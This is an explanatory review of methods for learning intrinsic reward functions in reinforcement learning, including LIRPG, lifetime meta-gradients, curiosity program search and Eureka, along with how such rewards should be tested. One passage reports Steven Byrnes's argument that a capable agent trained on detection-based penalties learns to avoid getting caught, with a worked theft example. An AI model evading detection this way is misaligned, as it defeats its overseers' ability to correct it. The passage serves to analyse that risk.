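Random ABC shows how much depends on the length of a lifetime. Over n episodes, with n at least 2, the plan of trying A, then C, and then keeping to the better one earns 0.25 + 0.396(n − 2) on average, or 0.396n − 0.542. Always going to C earns 0.25n, so trying both objects is the better plan when

$$0.146\,n > 0.542$$

which holds from four episodes on.

| Episodes in a lifetime | A, then C, then the better one | Always C | Difference |
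|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.00 | +0.04 |
| 10 | 3.42 | 2.50 | +0.92 |
| 50 | 19.25 | 12.50 | +6.75 |

If the designer sets the lifetime at two episodes, the optimal reward leads agents to visit C both times, and no plan that includes A does better. With three episodes, agents do better by visiting C first and going on to A only if C gave less than about 0.17, which yields 0.79 on average instead of 0.75. So the amount of curiosity in the optimal reward depends on the lifetime, which the designer may have picked for convenience.

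The lifetime can also be too long. A reward learned over 50 episodes may send every new agent to A immediately, and an agent with only three episodes then loses 0.10 on average by following the fixed plan.

Discounting has the same effect as shortening the lifetime. Zheng and colleagues discount the lifetime return by a factor of 0.99 per step. If a trip to an object takes four steps, each episode counts about 4% less than the one before, and the fixed plan, which begins with A, still moves ahead of always choosing C in the fourth episode. With a factor of 0.9, which the paper uses for the agent's own learning, each episode would count 34% less, and the fixed plan would never catch up, even over an endless lifetime.

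In a version of their world with food in boxes, Singh and colleagues left the boxes empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. If they had evaluated only those steps, every candidate reward function would have scored zero and the search could not have told them apart. Over the full lifetime, the best function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty and began eating at close to their full rate as soon as food appeared, whereas agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn to get food from the boxes.

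Zheng and colleagues tested this choice by training some reward functions to raise the lifetime return and others to raise the return of a single episode. The lifetime objective did better in Random ABC, in a variant where the rewards of A and C swap over time, and in Key-Box, where the agent must pick up a key before it can open one of three boxes. In all three, the agent learns what an object is worth by ending an episode on it, sometimes at a loss. The episode objective includes that loss but not what later episodes gain from the knowledge, so the outer loop learns a reward function that doesn't encourage the visit.

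They report no such advantage in Empty Rooms, where the agent searches four rooms for an invisible goal. This is probably because exploring there can lead to reward before the episode ends.

### The distribution of tasks

The score is an average over tasks, so the optimal reward reflects what those tasks have in common. In the world with food and water, thirst always prevented eating, and the reward found by the search penalized thirst. The corner with the water changed between lifetimes, so each agent had to learn the way there for itself.

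If the tasks are too similar, the search will find a reward function that relies on features they happen to share. Suppose the designer of Random ABC used only the lifetime in which A gives 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The best reward function would reward visits to A. It would earn 10.0 over 50 episodes in that lifetime, slightly more than the 9.9 from first trying both A and C. Over the full range of lifetimes, it would earn zero on average, while always going to C earns 12.5. If the distribution instead never gave A a reward above zero, the learned reward function would discourage visits to A just as it discourages visits to B.

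Widening the range as a precaution also has drawbacks. If B could yield up to 0.5 in training, it would often be worth trying, so agents would keep trying it even in a room where B is always bad. If no training task contains a particular exploit, the search will not favor a reward that discourages it.

A reward learned in one world can still work in another if the agent has the same weakness in both. Sorg and colleagues built a second world in which a fan blows the bird off the direct path, in a way its model can't represent, and tested each world's best reward in the other. In the dark-room world, the reward from the windy world earned 0.0896 worms per step, as much as the dark-room world's own best reward. In the windy world, the reward from the dark-room world earned 0.0782, compared with 0.0806 for the windy world's own best reward and 0.0335 for the extrinsic reward. Both learned rewards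 relied on the penalty for model errors, which doesn't refer to darkness or wind.

### What the reward function takes as input

A reward function can only distinguish situations that differ in its inputs. If it receives only the current time step, it can't give a higher reward for visiting C when the agent has already tried A than when it hasn't.

Zheng and colleagues compared a learned reward function that lacks the agent's whole history with their usual one, which has it, and found the history crucial for good performance. Each of their worlds requires some knowledge of the past, such as which squares the agent has visited or how much reward an object gave. The history might matter less in another setting, for example if the agent's policy had a memory.

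A designer can also leave out an input deliberately. In the boxes world, the candidate rewards depended on hunger and the state of the boxes but not on the agent's location, so no candidate could reward the agent for standing in a particular corner. This also kept the number of functions to try manageable.

### The set of candidates

A search can find the best reward only if the set being searched includes it. For example, a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty is missing from a set of rewards that ignore thirst, and also from a grid of values in steps of 0.1. Singh and colleagues say they chose the values for the boxes world based on their experience with various reward functions there. Some of the hand-design had therefore moved from the reward itself to the list of rewards to try.

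Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. A sophisticated way of choosing among candidate reward functions doesn't help if every candidate would make a powerful agent dangerous. He calls a space of such candidates with a hundred adjustable parameters a "100-dimensional snake pit".

Byrnes thinks the usual spaces of reward functions look like this because almost every reward function in the literature has the same flaw. A designer may want to give negative reward for lying and stealing, but the penalty only arrives when something detects the offence. In practice the designer is penalising getting caught, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid detection.

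Byrnes accepts some search, because settings such as the relative strength of human drives may be impossible to guess without trial and error. But he wants theory to first supply a search space that contains some good candidates. Even then, he warns, tests of those candidates could mislead, because an AI might come to care about the other AIs in its training world but not about humans.

The argument for searching is that outcomes are easier to specify than the behaviour that leads to them. "Count the meals" is a complete score for the world with food and water, but nobody would have guessed a thirst penalty of 0.04 from it. Sorg and colleagues likewise expected the signs of their best weights but had no clear idea of the sizes. Writing the reward by hand requires the designer to know a great deal. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) develops two methods in which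 an expert who already has the optimal policy writes helpful rewards for an agent. In a third method, the agent designs its own reward as it learns, without an expert.

The argument for searching holds in the small worlds described here, and Byrnes's objection doesn't apply. Only the number of meals mattered, the researchers could measure it for every candidate reward, and some candidates did well by that measure.

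The objection becomes serious when the score leaves out part of the outcome. Suppose an agent gains 1 from a theft but loses 3 if someone notices. If someone notices half of all thefts, stealing has an expected value of −0.5, and the search will select a reward that discourages it. But if the agent can learn a route on which someone notices only one theft in ten, stealing is worth 0.7, and the search will instead select a reward that leads agents to that route. The designer wanted no theft at all. A reward function that prevents theft may well be among the candidates, but the search will discard it because it scores lower.

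A larger space of reward functions, such as all those a neural network can compute, is therefore only a partial answer to Byrnes. It is more likely to contain a good reward, but the search still selects a reward by the same score. Byrnes's premise that every available reward would make a powerful agent dangerous is also unproven. He infers it from how such agents would learn, and experiments in which simulated birds look for worms can't confirm or refute it.

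## Ways of learning the reward

Once the designer has chosen the candidate reward functions, the tasks and the score, they need a way to find a good candidate. Singh's group could try every reward function on their list, but that is impossible when the reward function is a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights.

One way to learn a reward is to calculate how a small change in it would change what the agent learns. Other methods train the reward function as a second agent, search over short reward programs, or have a language model write the reward as code. All of these methods have an inner loop that trains agents on the current reward and an outer loop that changes the reward according to how well those agents do.

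### Following the gradient through a policy update

LIRPG, short for Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient, is the 2018 method of Zheng and colleagues. It has two sets of parameters, θ for the agent's policy and η for the learned reward. The agent first plays an episode and updates its policy in the usual way:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, G^{\text{ex+in}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

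Here α is the step size and G is the return from that point on, counting the extrinsic reward plus λ times the learned reward. The last factor is the direction to move θ to make the chosen action more probable.

The outer loop then changes η to raise the extrinsic return alone, written J. The reward parameters affect J only through the updated policy, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

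$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}} = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}}\; \nabla_\eta \theta'$$

The first factor is the effect of the new policy on the extrinsic return, and the second is the effect of the reward on the new policy. To find the second, differentiate the policy update with respect to η. The old policy and the extrinsic rewards don't depend on η, so they drop out, leaving

$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha \lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i, a_i)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

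The method then moves the reward parameters by a step of size β along the product of the two factors. This product is called a meta-gradient because it is a gradient taken through another gradient step.

Strictly, calculating the first factor requires a new episode played with the updated policy. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and reweight each action by how much more or less likely the updated policy is to choose it.

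### An example with two actions

In a worked example, an agent has two actions and chooses action 1 with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). It starts at θ = 0, so each action has probability 1/2. The learned reward is η for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and it is the agent's only training signal. The inner step size is 1.

The expected learned reward is ησ(θ). The slope of σ at zero is 0.25, so one exact policy update gives θ′ = 0.25η.

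Suppose action 1 has an extrinsic reward of +1 and action 2 has none. The extrinsic return after the update is σ(0.25η). Its derivative at η = 0 is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, where the first factor is the effect of η on θ′ and the second is the effect of θ′ on the return. An outer step of size 10 raises η from 0 to 0.625. A fresh agent that makes one update on this learned reward moves to θ′ = 0.156 and chooses action 1 with probability 0.539.

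If action 1 has an extrinsic reward of −1, the meta-gradient is −0.0625. The same outer step sets η to −0.625, and the agent's probability of choosing action 1 falls to 0.461. Under the same rule, changing only the extrinsic reward turned the earlier bonus into a penalty.

Nothing in this example stops η from growing. In the +1 case, a second outer step raises it to about 1.25, and every further step raises it again, because a larger reward always moves a one-update agent further towards the better action. LIRPG prevents this by limiting its reward network's output to between −1 and 1.

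### Results of LIRPG

Zheng and colleagues added the learned reward to A2C, a standard policy gradient algorithm, and trained it on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps each. A2C did better with the learned reward than without it in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine of them. The learned reward also did better than a small constant reward for every step the agent stays alive in every game except Space Invaders and Asterix.

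The comparison is somewhat biased towards the learned reward. For each game, the researchers tried several values of λ and of a second setting and plotted the best results, while the A2C agent kept its standard settings. They tuned the constant reward on only two games. They also chose games in which A2C already did well but had room to improve, and included none of the six hard exploration games from the random network distillation experiments. The results are good evidence that a learned reward can speed up learning, but little evidence about whether it can replace a curiosity bonus.

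A second set of experiments used simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with PPO as the learning algorithm. To make the task harder, the researchers accumulated the extrinsic reward and delivered it only every 20 steps. The learned reward clearly helped on four of the five bodies but made learning worse on the four-legged Ant. The researchers did not tune settings for individual bodies here, which makes the four successes more convincing.

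They also trained the MuJoCo agents on the learned reward alone. Compared with training on the sum of the learned and task rewards, this did about as well on three bodies, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A learned reward can therefore replace the task reward in the agent's own updates, at least while the outer loop continues to correct it using the task reward.

LIRPG learns the policy and the reward together on one task, so it needs no separate training phase. But its outer loop measures only how one policy update affects the return of an episode, and its reward function has no memory of earlier episodes.

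### Learning over whole lifetimes

The 2020 method of Zheng and colleagues addresses both limitations. Its reward function is a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. At each step it takes in the latest state, action and extrinsic reward and whether the episode has ended, and it retains its memory when a new episode begins. The outer loop proceeds as follows:

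1. Draw a task and a random policy to begin a lifetime.
2. Let the agent act for a short stretch and update its policy on the learned reward. Repeat this until it has made N updates.
3. Change the reward network in the direction that raises the lifetime return, following its effects back through those N updates only.
4. Continue the lifetime from the current policy, and start a new one when it ends.

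All the experiments limited the gradient to five policy updates (N = 5), because a lifetime can include thousands of updates and following the gradient through all of them would take too much computation. In Random ABC, the policy is updated every four steps, so five updates cover 20 steps of a lifetime of up to 500.

A reward that sends the agent to A may lose something within those 20 steps and gain only later. To count the gain, a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V, estimates how much extrinsic reward is still to come, given the history τ so far. The lifetime return is then approximated by

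$$G^{\text{life}}_t \approx \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n V(\tau_{t+n})$$

Suppose an agent visits A in its first episode and gets −0.4, so the first term is negative. But the agent's history now includes A's value, and V can learn from many earlier lifetimes that agents with such histories later earn more than agents that never tried A. On average over lifetimes, the estimate can then favour the visit, and the outer loop increases the learned reward for it. If V is inaccurate, so is this credit.

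Learning this way takes a lot of experience. Each update of the reward network averaged over 64 lifetimes running in parallel, and training took 200,000 updates. For Random ABC, that is about 256 million steps, or more than half a million lifetimes in a room of 25 squares.

With that much experience, one could instead train a policy that retains information from earlier episodes, and reuse that policy directly. Zheng and colleagues tested such a policy, called RL², and it did better than agents trained with the learned reward. Those agents start from a random policy, whereas the RL² agent has already learned to move around the room.

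*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* tested whether a learned reward still works when the agent changes. One test swapped the meanings of left and right and of up and down, and another added four diagonal moves. The learned reward still trained new agents successfully, because it depends on where the agent goes rather than on which action takes it there. It also worked for agents that used Q-learning, although the outer loop had trained it only with policy gradient agents. RL², which learns a policy rather than a reward, did poorly in Random ABC when the actions were swapped. A learned reward is therefore less tied to one agent than the examples of birds with limited memory suggest, although these tests don't show that it is the best reward for the new agents.

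### Errors in the meta-gradient

The two-action example used exact averages and followed every update. Real methods estimate the averages from a few sampled actions and follow only some of the updates. Both approximations introduce errors, which the same example can illustrate. Suppose η has reached 4, so an exact policy update moves θ from 0 to 1.

An agent that learns from a single sampled action makes that update only on average. Half the time it takes action 1, and θ jumps to 2. The other half, it takes action 2 and receives nothing, so θ stays at 0. The meta-gradient depends on the slope of σ, which is 0.197 at θ = 1 but averages 0.178 over θ = 2 and θ = 0. The estimated effect of the new policy on the return is therefore about 10% too small on average. Averaging over more such agents doesn't remove this error, so each agent has to base its update on more actions.

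*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) derives an upper limit on this error. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled trajectories, so halving it takes four times as much data, and it grows rapidly with the number of policy updates. The paper defines the error relative to an agent that follows the exact average gradient. No real agent does this, so part of what the paper counts as bias may reflect how agents actually learn.

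The second error arises only when the meta-gradient passes through more than one policy update. Changing η alters the first update, which alters how often the agent takes action 1 before the second update. Standard gradient software leaves out this change because it treats the sampled actions as fixed data. In the example, the true effect of η on θ after two updates is 0.356, but the software's estimate averages 0.303 no matter how many actions the agent samples.

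Truncation can make a larger difference. If the calculation follows only the second update, the estimated effect is 0.197, not much more than half the true value. The sign is still correct, so the reward would improve, but more slowly. Truncation is riskier when a reward's early and late effects have opposite signs, as they can when an agent gives up reward early on to explore. The lifetime value function then has to compensate for what the truncated gradient omits.

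Liu and colleagues tested how sampling affects LIRPG's meta-gradient estimates in small random environments. With one policy update, the standard estimate agreed with the exact meta-gradient about as well as a corrected one did. With five updates, the standard estimate agreed poorly, while the corrected one still agreed fairly well. The original LIRPG avoids this problem because it uses one update, but Liu and colleagues list the 2020 lifetime method among those affected.

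In another experiment, on Atari games, an agent learned the discount factor and a related setting instead of a reward. With three updates and no correction, it did worse than A2C with fixed settings. The correction improved its results substantially. Since a poor meta-gradient can make an agent do worse than it would with no meta-gradient, any test of a learned reward should include an agent without a learned reward.

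### The reward function as a second agent

In *Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) treat the reward function as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives, and train it without meta-gradients. At each step, a recurrent network outputs a normal distribution, from which the learner's reward is sampled. When the learner's lifetime ends, the outer loop uses PPO to make the rewards that preceded a high extrinsic return more probable.

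In the two-action example, the outer loop would try different values of η and compare the results without calculating how η affects the policy. This method is simple but noisy. After one update, an agent trained with η = 1 chooses the better action with probability 0.562, compared with 0.438 for η = −1. If each agent then acts once, the outer loop needs about 130 agents for each value of η before the difference is twice its standard error.

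The black-box method works with almost any learning algorithm in the inner loop. Meta-gradients require one whose updates are differentiable with respect to the reward, and differentiating through gradient updates takes a lot of computation. The black-box method avoids this computation, and researchers don't have to choose how many updates to differentiate through.

Pappalardo and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach a point, close a door or press a button. Each task had 50 versions for training the reward and 50 new ones for testing it, with the target or object in a different position in each. An agent's lifetime was only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes. In the tests, a new agent trained on the learned reward succeeded far more often than one rewarded for completing the task, which made almost no progress. The agent with the learned reward also did better than one with a hand-written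 reward that guided it towards the goal throughout.

The outer loop used that hand-written guidance as the score when training the reward network. During the tests, the network received only the rewards for success and failure. The experiment shows that a learned reward can carry detailed guidance over to tasks that lack it, but someone still had to write the guidance for the training tasks.

The reward worked equally well on training and test versions of the same kind of task. In another experiment, the researchers trained it on ten kinds of task, such as opening a door or a window, and tested it on five new kinds, such as opening a drawer or pulling a lever. Agents still improved on the new kinds, but their success rates were considerably lower than on the training tasks. The researchers suggest comparing the method with meta-gradients but did not run that comparison, so it is unclear whether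 the method's extra noise cancels out its savings in computation.

### Searching over programs

The two approaches so far produce a reward made of a large set of network weights, which a person can't read. Search can instead produce a short formula or program. Genetic programming starts with a population of programs, scores each one, and makes new ones by altering and recombining the best. Niekum, Barto and Spector applied it to reward functions in 2010.

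*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes such early evolutionary searches as limited to adjusting parameters within a given template. That description fits searches over a fixed list of numbers, such as Metoyer's, which used the evolutionary method CMA-ES to search over twelve numbers. It fits genetic programming less well, because genetic programming can normally also change the form of an expression.

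Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched for complete curiosity algorithms. Each candidate is a program of at most seven operations, built from ready-made parts that include neural networks that learn while the agent acts, memories of recent states, and measures of distance. These parts can be combined to express random network distillation and the core of ICM.

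This limit still leaves many programs. The researchers removed duplicates by feeding the same invented data to pairs of programs and comparing their outputs. They also removed programs whose networks could reach a perfect score without using the data. About 52,000 programs remained.

The researchers scored each program by placing an agent in a simple room and counting how many different squares it visited over 2,500 steps. They used a model to predict each program's performance from its parts, ran the most promising programs first, and stopped runs early if they fell well behind the best so far. The search tried 26,000 programs and took 13 GPU-days, split across 32 GPUs. Most programs did poorly, and only about 0.5% did significantly better.

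The best program has only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that follows the action, then applies that network to the states before and after each action. The reward is larger when the two predictions differ more, so the agent is rewarded for moving between situations in which it tends to act differently. Of the best 16 programs, 13 are versions of this idea, which Alet and colleagues had not seen proposed before.

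They ran a second, smaller search for a way to combine the curiosity reward i with the extrinsic reward r. Scored on a task in which the agent lands a spacecraft, the best of 2,500 formulas was

$$\hat r_t = \frac{(1 + i_t - t/T)\, i_t + (t/T)\, r_t}{1 + i_t}$$

where T is the length of the agent's lifetime. If i is 0.1 and r is 1, the agent receives 0.1 at the beginning of its life, 0.51 halfway through and 0.92 at the end. The formula therefore moves from curiosity to the task without a designer having set the schedule, though it needs to know in advance how long the agent will live.

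The programs also worked in environments that had little in common with the room. The table gives the range within one standard deviation of the mean episode reward for two simulated bodies. The weak baselines used constant or random intrinsic rewards.

| Intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baselines | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Best 16 programs from the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
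| Three published algorithms | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The search matched human designs, which is impressive for 13 days of computing. But it doesn't show that curiosity emerges because it is useful. The first score was the number of squares visited, so the researchers had already decided that the agent should explore. The search found a new way to reward exploration, and the extrinsic reward then influenced how the two rewards were combined.

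Like a count bonus, a curiosity program of this kind can't steer new agents away from B in Random ABC, because its networks' weights are reset at the start of each lifetime. The program is general enough to run both in a room and on a robot, but that generality also prevents it from storing facts about either.

### Rewards written by a language model

Eureka, Ma and colleagues' method, replaces the random changes of an evolutionary search with a language model's suggestions. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 received the source code of a simulated environment, without its reward function, and a text description of the task. It then wrote 16 different reward functions in Python.

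The system trained an agent on each reward function that ran and measured the result with the task's own score. It then gave the model the best function, along with a record of how each reward term and the score had changed during training, and the model wrote 16 new versions. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task. This produced up to 400 reward functions per task, so the method depends on a simulator that can train agents very quickly.

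The record of the separate terms matters because a low score alone doesn't show what went wrong. For instance, a term that never changes during training probably isn't helping the agent learn. When the researchers gave the model only the score, without this record, the average result on nine of the tasks dropped by 28.6%. Improving earlier attempts also helped, since two rounds of 16 functions did better than 32 written at once.

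Eureka was tested on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot, including 20 tasks for a pair of hands. Its rewards reportedly beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks in 83% of cases, or 24 of 29. Eureka did at least as well as the human rewards on the same number of tasks, so the 83% seems to include ties. The learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards, which makes the result more impressive. But Eureka tried 400 versions of each reward, and the people who wrote the human rewards are unlikely to have tried that many.

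Since the rewards are ordinary code, we can check them. One example in the paper is for a hand that must turn an object. An early version adds the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so it pays the hand for staying away. A revision corrects this. Another revision adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

$$\text{penalty} = 0.2\, e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)} \quad \text{for } \omega > 0.5$$

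where ω is the speed of rotation. The penalty is nearly 0.2 just above the limit but only 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. It therefore hardly discourages fast spinning at all, although the code calls it an angular velocity penalty. The search keeps whatever raises the score, and a term can survive without doing what its name suggests. Someone who reads the code can notice this, whereas the same mistake in a neural network would be much harder to find.

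An agent can also score well but lack something people care about. In one experiment, the score for a simulated humanoid measured running speed but not safety. A person watched the humanoid run and described in words what should change, and the model revised the reward accordingly. The new agent ran somewhat more slowly, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its safer and steadier gait.

Eureka is strong evidence that a language model can replace an expert in writing detailed reward functions for a known task. Its rewards mostly measure how close the agent is to a known goal, so it doesn't test learned curiosity. Newer models write much better code than GPT-4, which Eureka used, but they would still need a score that captures what the designer wants. A language model can also supply judgements instead of code. Motif, for example, trains a reward on a language model's preferences between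 events in a game.

### Learning the update rule instead

The outer loop can also learn other parts of the agent's training. Pappalardo and colleagues tried learning an advantage function, which scores each action separately, whereas a reward also credits the actions that led up to it. The learned advantage function did slightly better than the learned reward on some tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, an earlier method called LPG goes further and learns a network that replaces the reinforcement learning algorithm.

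The most successful example of this approach is *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), by Oh and colleagues. They used the experience of many agents in many environments to learn an update rule, which determines how an agent changes its policy and predictions after each stretch of experience. The rule outperformed hand-designed algorithms on the standard set of Atari games and also did well in environments they had not used to discover it.

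This is good evidence that outer-loop learning can work far beyond small grid worlds. But the outer loop learned an update rule, not a reward. The agents' reward still came from the games' own scores, so the result doesn't show that a learned reward would stay aligned with the extrinsic reward at the same scale.

### Cost, readability and data

The step counts in this table are from the main experiments and are not directly comparable, because a step in a grid world takes far less computation than a step in a physics simulation.

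| Method | Cost of learning the reward | Form of the result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRPG | A second network trained alongside the policy, for 50 million steps per Atari run | Network weights | One task, and policy updates with derivatives |
| Lifetime meta-gradients | 200,000 reward updates, each averaged over 64 lifetimes | Network weights with a memory | Many related tasks, and policy updates with derivatives |
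| Black-box reward agent | 120,000 steps for each reward update | Network weights with a memory | Many related tasks |
| Search over curiosity programs | 26,000 programs tried in 13 processor days | A program of at most seven operations | A cheap environment that ranks programs much as harder ones would |
| Eureka | Up to 400 reward functions per task, with a training run for each | Python code with named terms | The environment's variables, a description of the task, and a fast simulator |

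Short programs can still be hard to understand. Three of the best 16 curiosity programs used a different idea from the winner, and Alet and colleagues had trouble working out what these three computed, even though each had at most seven operations.

The lifetime and black-box methods suit a task like Random ABC best, because their rewards can carry knowledge both between lifetimes and between episodes. These rewards are also the hardest to inspect, so the only practical way to find out what one has learned is to train agents on it and observe their behavior.

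## Testing whether curiosity is learned

Alet and colleagues scored their curiosity programs by how many squares an agent visited, so their search was bound to favour exploration. A better test scores a reward only by how well agents do at the task, then checks whether they explore. Zheng and colleagues ran this kind of test in a grid world called Empty Rooms.

### A hidden goal in four rooms

The agent starts every episode in the middle of the top-left of four rooms. One square is the goal, but the agent can't see which. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal and gets a reward, or after 100 steps. The environment picks the goal at random at the start of each lifetime and leaves it in place for 200 episodes. The agent therefore has to search only once, and then does best by walking straight back to the goal in every episode.

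Zheng and colleagues trained new agents on the learned reward alone and compared them with agents trained on the extrinsic reward, with or without a count bonus. Averaged over 30 random seeds, agents with the learned reward learned faster than both other groups. The paper presents these results as learning curves and doesn't list scores.

Maps of an agent's first 3,000 steps show that the learned reward has two phases. Until the agent finds the goal, the reward encourages it to visit new places. Afterwards, the reward encourages it to return to the goal and no longer favours exploration. In one of the mapped lifetimes, the agent finds the goal early and the reward changes early too, which suggests that finding the goal triggers the change rather than elapsed time.

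The researchers drew the same maps for the count bonus and for ICM. Both bonuses encouraged exploration at first but hindered the agent once it had found the goal.

### Why a bonus doesn't make the switch

A count bonus depends on where the agent has been and not on what it found there. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and lies ten steps from the start, and the agent is about to walk there for the 25th time. Each square on the way now earns a bonus of β/5. The agent could instead take a route through 30 squares it has never entered, each of which earns β. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are

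$$\text{goal: } 0.39 + 1.30\,\beta \qquad\qquad \text{new squares: } 9.58\,\beta$$

If β is above about 0.047, the new squares have the higher return, even though nothing useful is left to find. A smaller β avoids this but slows the search. In the simplest policy gradient methods, the size of an update is proportional to the return, which consists only of the bonus until the agent finds the goal.

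*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus can bias the trained policy away from the best one, and it allows the weight of the bonus to shrink over time. In Empty Rooms, though, whoever sets the schedule for shrinking it would have to guess when the agent will find the goal, which could be in episode 2 or episode 150.

The learned reward can switch because its inputs include past extrinsic rewards and because every training lifetime had exactly one goal. If some lifetimes had also contained a second, more rewarding goal, stopping the search at the first would often have been a mistake, and the outer loop would probably have found a reward that kept agents exploring longer.

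A designer who knew that there was only one goal could also write a reward that switches, for example by using information gain, one of the objectives that Viteri and colleagues study. If the goal is equally likely to be on any of 100 squares, checking the first square yields 0.08 bits on average. Once the agent has found the goal, no uncertainty remains, so further visits yield no information and only the extrinsic reward attracts the agent. A simpler method is to cancel the count bonus after the first extrinsic reward, which takes one line of code. Zheng and colleagues hand-wrote a benchmark strategy for Random ABC but describe none for Empty Rooms. Their experiment shows that an outer loop can discover this rule from experience, but it doesn't show that the rule is hard to write by hand.

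### A key with no reward of its own

Key-Box turns the three objects of Random ABC into boxes and adds a key. The agent must pick up the key, which gives a reward of 0, before it can open a box. Opening a box gives that box's reward and ends the episode. The boxes' rewards come from the same ranges as in Random ABC and stay fixed for a lifetime of 5,000 episodes, but the agent, the key and the boxes start each episode in random places.

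The world therefore has more than 3 billion states, about the number of ways to place five things on different squares of a nine-by-nine grid. An agent can't visit them all, and a count of visits to each exact state would almost always be zero or one. But the large number comes from rearranging a few objects under rules that fit in two sentences, so it doesn't make Key-Box comparable to a video game.

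With the learned reward, agents explored nearly as well as possible. Agents with only the extrinsic reward didn't learn to open any box, probably in part because the boxes' average rewards cancel out. An agent that fetches the key and opens a box at random therefore earns nothing on average. In half of all lifetimes it loses reward by doing this, and training then discourages it from fetching the key at all.

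Zheng and colleagues conclude that the learned reward captures a causal relationship, that the key is necessary for opening a box. The reward does use a fact that held in every training lifetime, much as the best reward in Singh's world of food and boxes encouraged agents to open boxes. But the result would look the same if the network had only learned that picking up the key tends to come before a reward. Putting new agents in a room where the boxes open without the key could distinguish the two explanations. A reward function that represented the causal relationship, and could update it from the agent's history, would stop encouraging the detour to the key. Zheng and colleagues report no such test.

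### Experience from earlier lifetimes

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the learned reward has a large advantage over the bonuses in these comparisons. It carries over knowledge from earlier lifetimes, while an agent with a bonus starts with none.

In Empty Rooms, the reward network trained for about 512 million steps, twice as many as in Random ABC, because its agents took eight steps per policy update instead of four. A new agent's whole lifetime is at most 20,000 steps, so the learned reward had used at least 25,600 lifetimes of experience before the comparison began. Even if it saved every new agent an entire lifetime of experience, 25,600 agents would have to use it to save as many steps as its training took.

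The fairer comparisons are with methods that also learn from earlier lifetimes. The paper includes two, RL² and MAML, which both transfer a policy instead of a reward. MAML learns a starting policy that can adapt to a new task in a few updates.

| Method | What it carries over from earlier lifetimes | Result on unchanged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward alone | Nothing | Learns more slowly than with the learned reward |
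| Extrinsic reward plus count bonus | Nothing | Learns more slowly than with the learned reward |
| MAML | A starting policy | Good from the start, but the learned reward does better overall |
| RL² | A policy with a memory | Good from the start and better overall than the learned reward, which ends at about the same level |

Like RL² agents, MAML agents have the advantage of knowing how to move around from the first episode. If the tasks and the agent's controls stay the same, RL² is the better choice. Zheng and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they base their case for learning a reward on the tests in which the agent changes.

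Researchers have since tried policy transfer on larger tasks. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) combine an RL²-style method with behaviour learned without task reward. They trained a simulated robot arm on 45 tasks from MetaWorld, the collection that Pappalardo and colleagues also used. The combined method did about as well as ordinary policy transfer on those tasks but failed on the five held-out tasks.

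Their agent can be set to follow the extrinsic reward or to explore. When it followed the extrinsic reward, the arm mostly repeated its first attempt from one episode to the next, but when set to explore, it kept reaching new parts of the table. The exploration setting relies on a hand-designed bonus for novelty within a series of episodes, and the user sets the bonus's weight when running the agent. So training for extrinsic return across many tasks doesn't always produce visible exploration.

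### What a fairer test would equalise

A fairer test would also tune the hand-designed bonus on the same training lifetimes. An outer loop could choose the bonus's weight, schedule and switch-off condition to maximize lifetime return. New agents would then learn new tasks with one reward or the other. If agents with the learned reward still did better, the advantage would have to come from its more flexible form, since both rewards had been fitted to the training tasks.

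Both rewards should also have the same inputs, including the past extrinsic rewards that a count bonus ignores. The weight of the count bonus matters too, but the paper's list of settings doesn't include it, so we can't tell whether a better weight would have narrowed the gap. The results should include the steps spent in the outer loop, and the comparison should include RL².

Unequal information is also a problem when testing rewards written by language models. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model reads a description of the environment, writes a reward function and can revise it up to three times after short trial runs. The paper compares this reward with random network distillation, partly because that method needs no knowledge of the task. If the written reward performs better in such a comparison, much of its advantage may come from the description.

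Pappalardo and colleagues tested their learned reward on harder tasks than Zheng's group did, but did not compare it with any exploration bonus. In Metoyer's work, a reward found by search beat an exploration bonus for novelty within the episode on a single held-out task.

### Three claims about curiosity

The statement that curiosity was learned can mean three different things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

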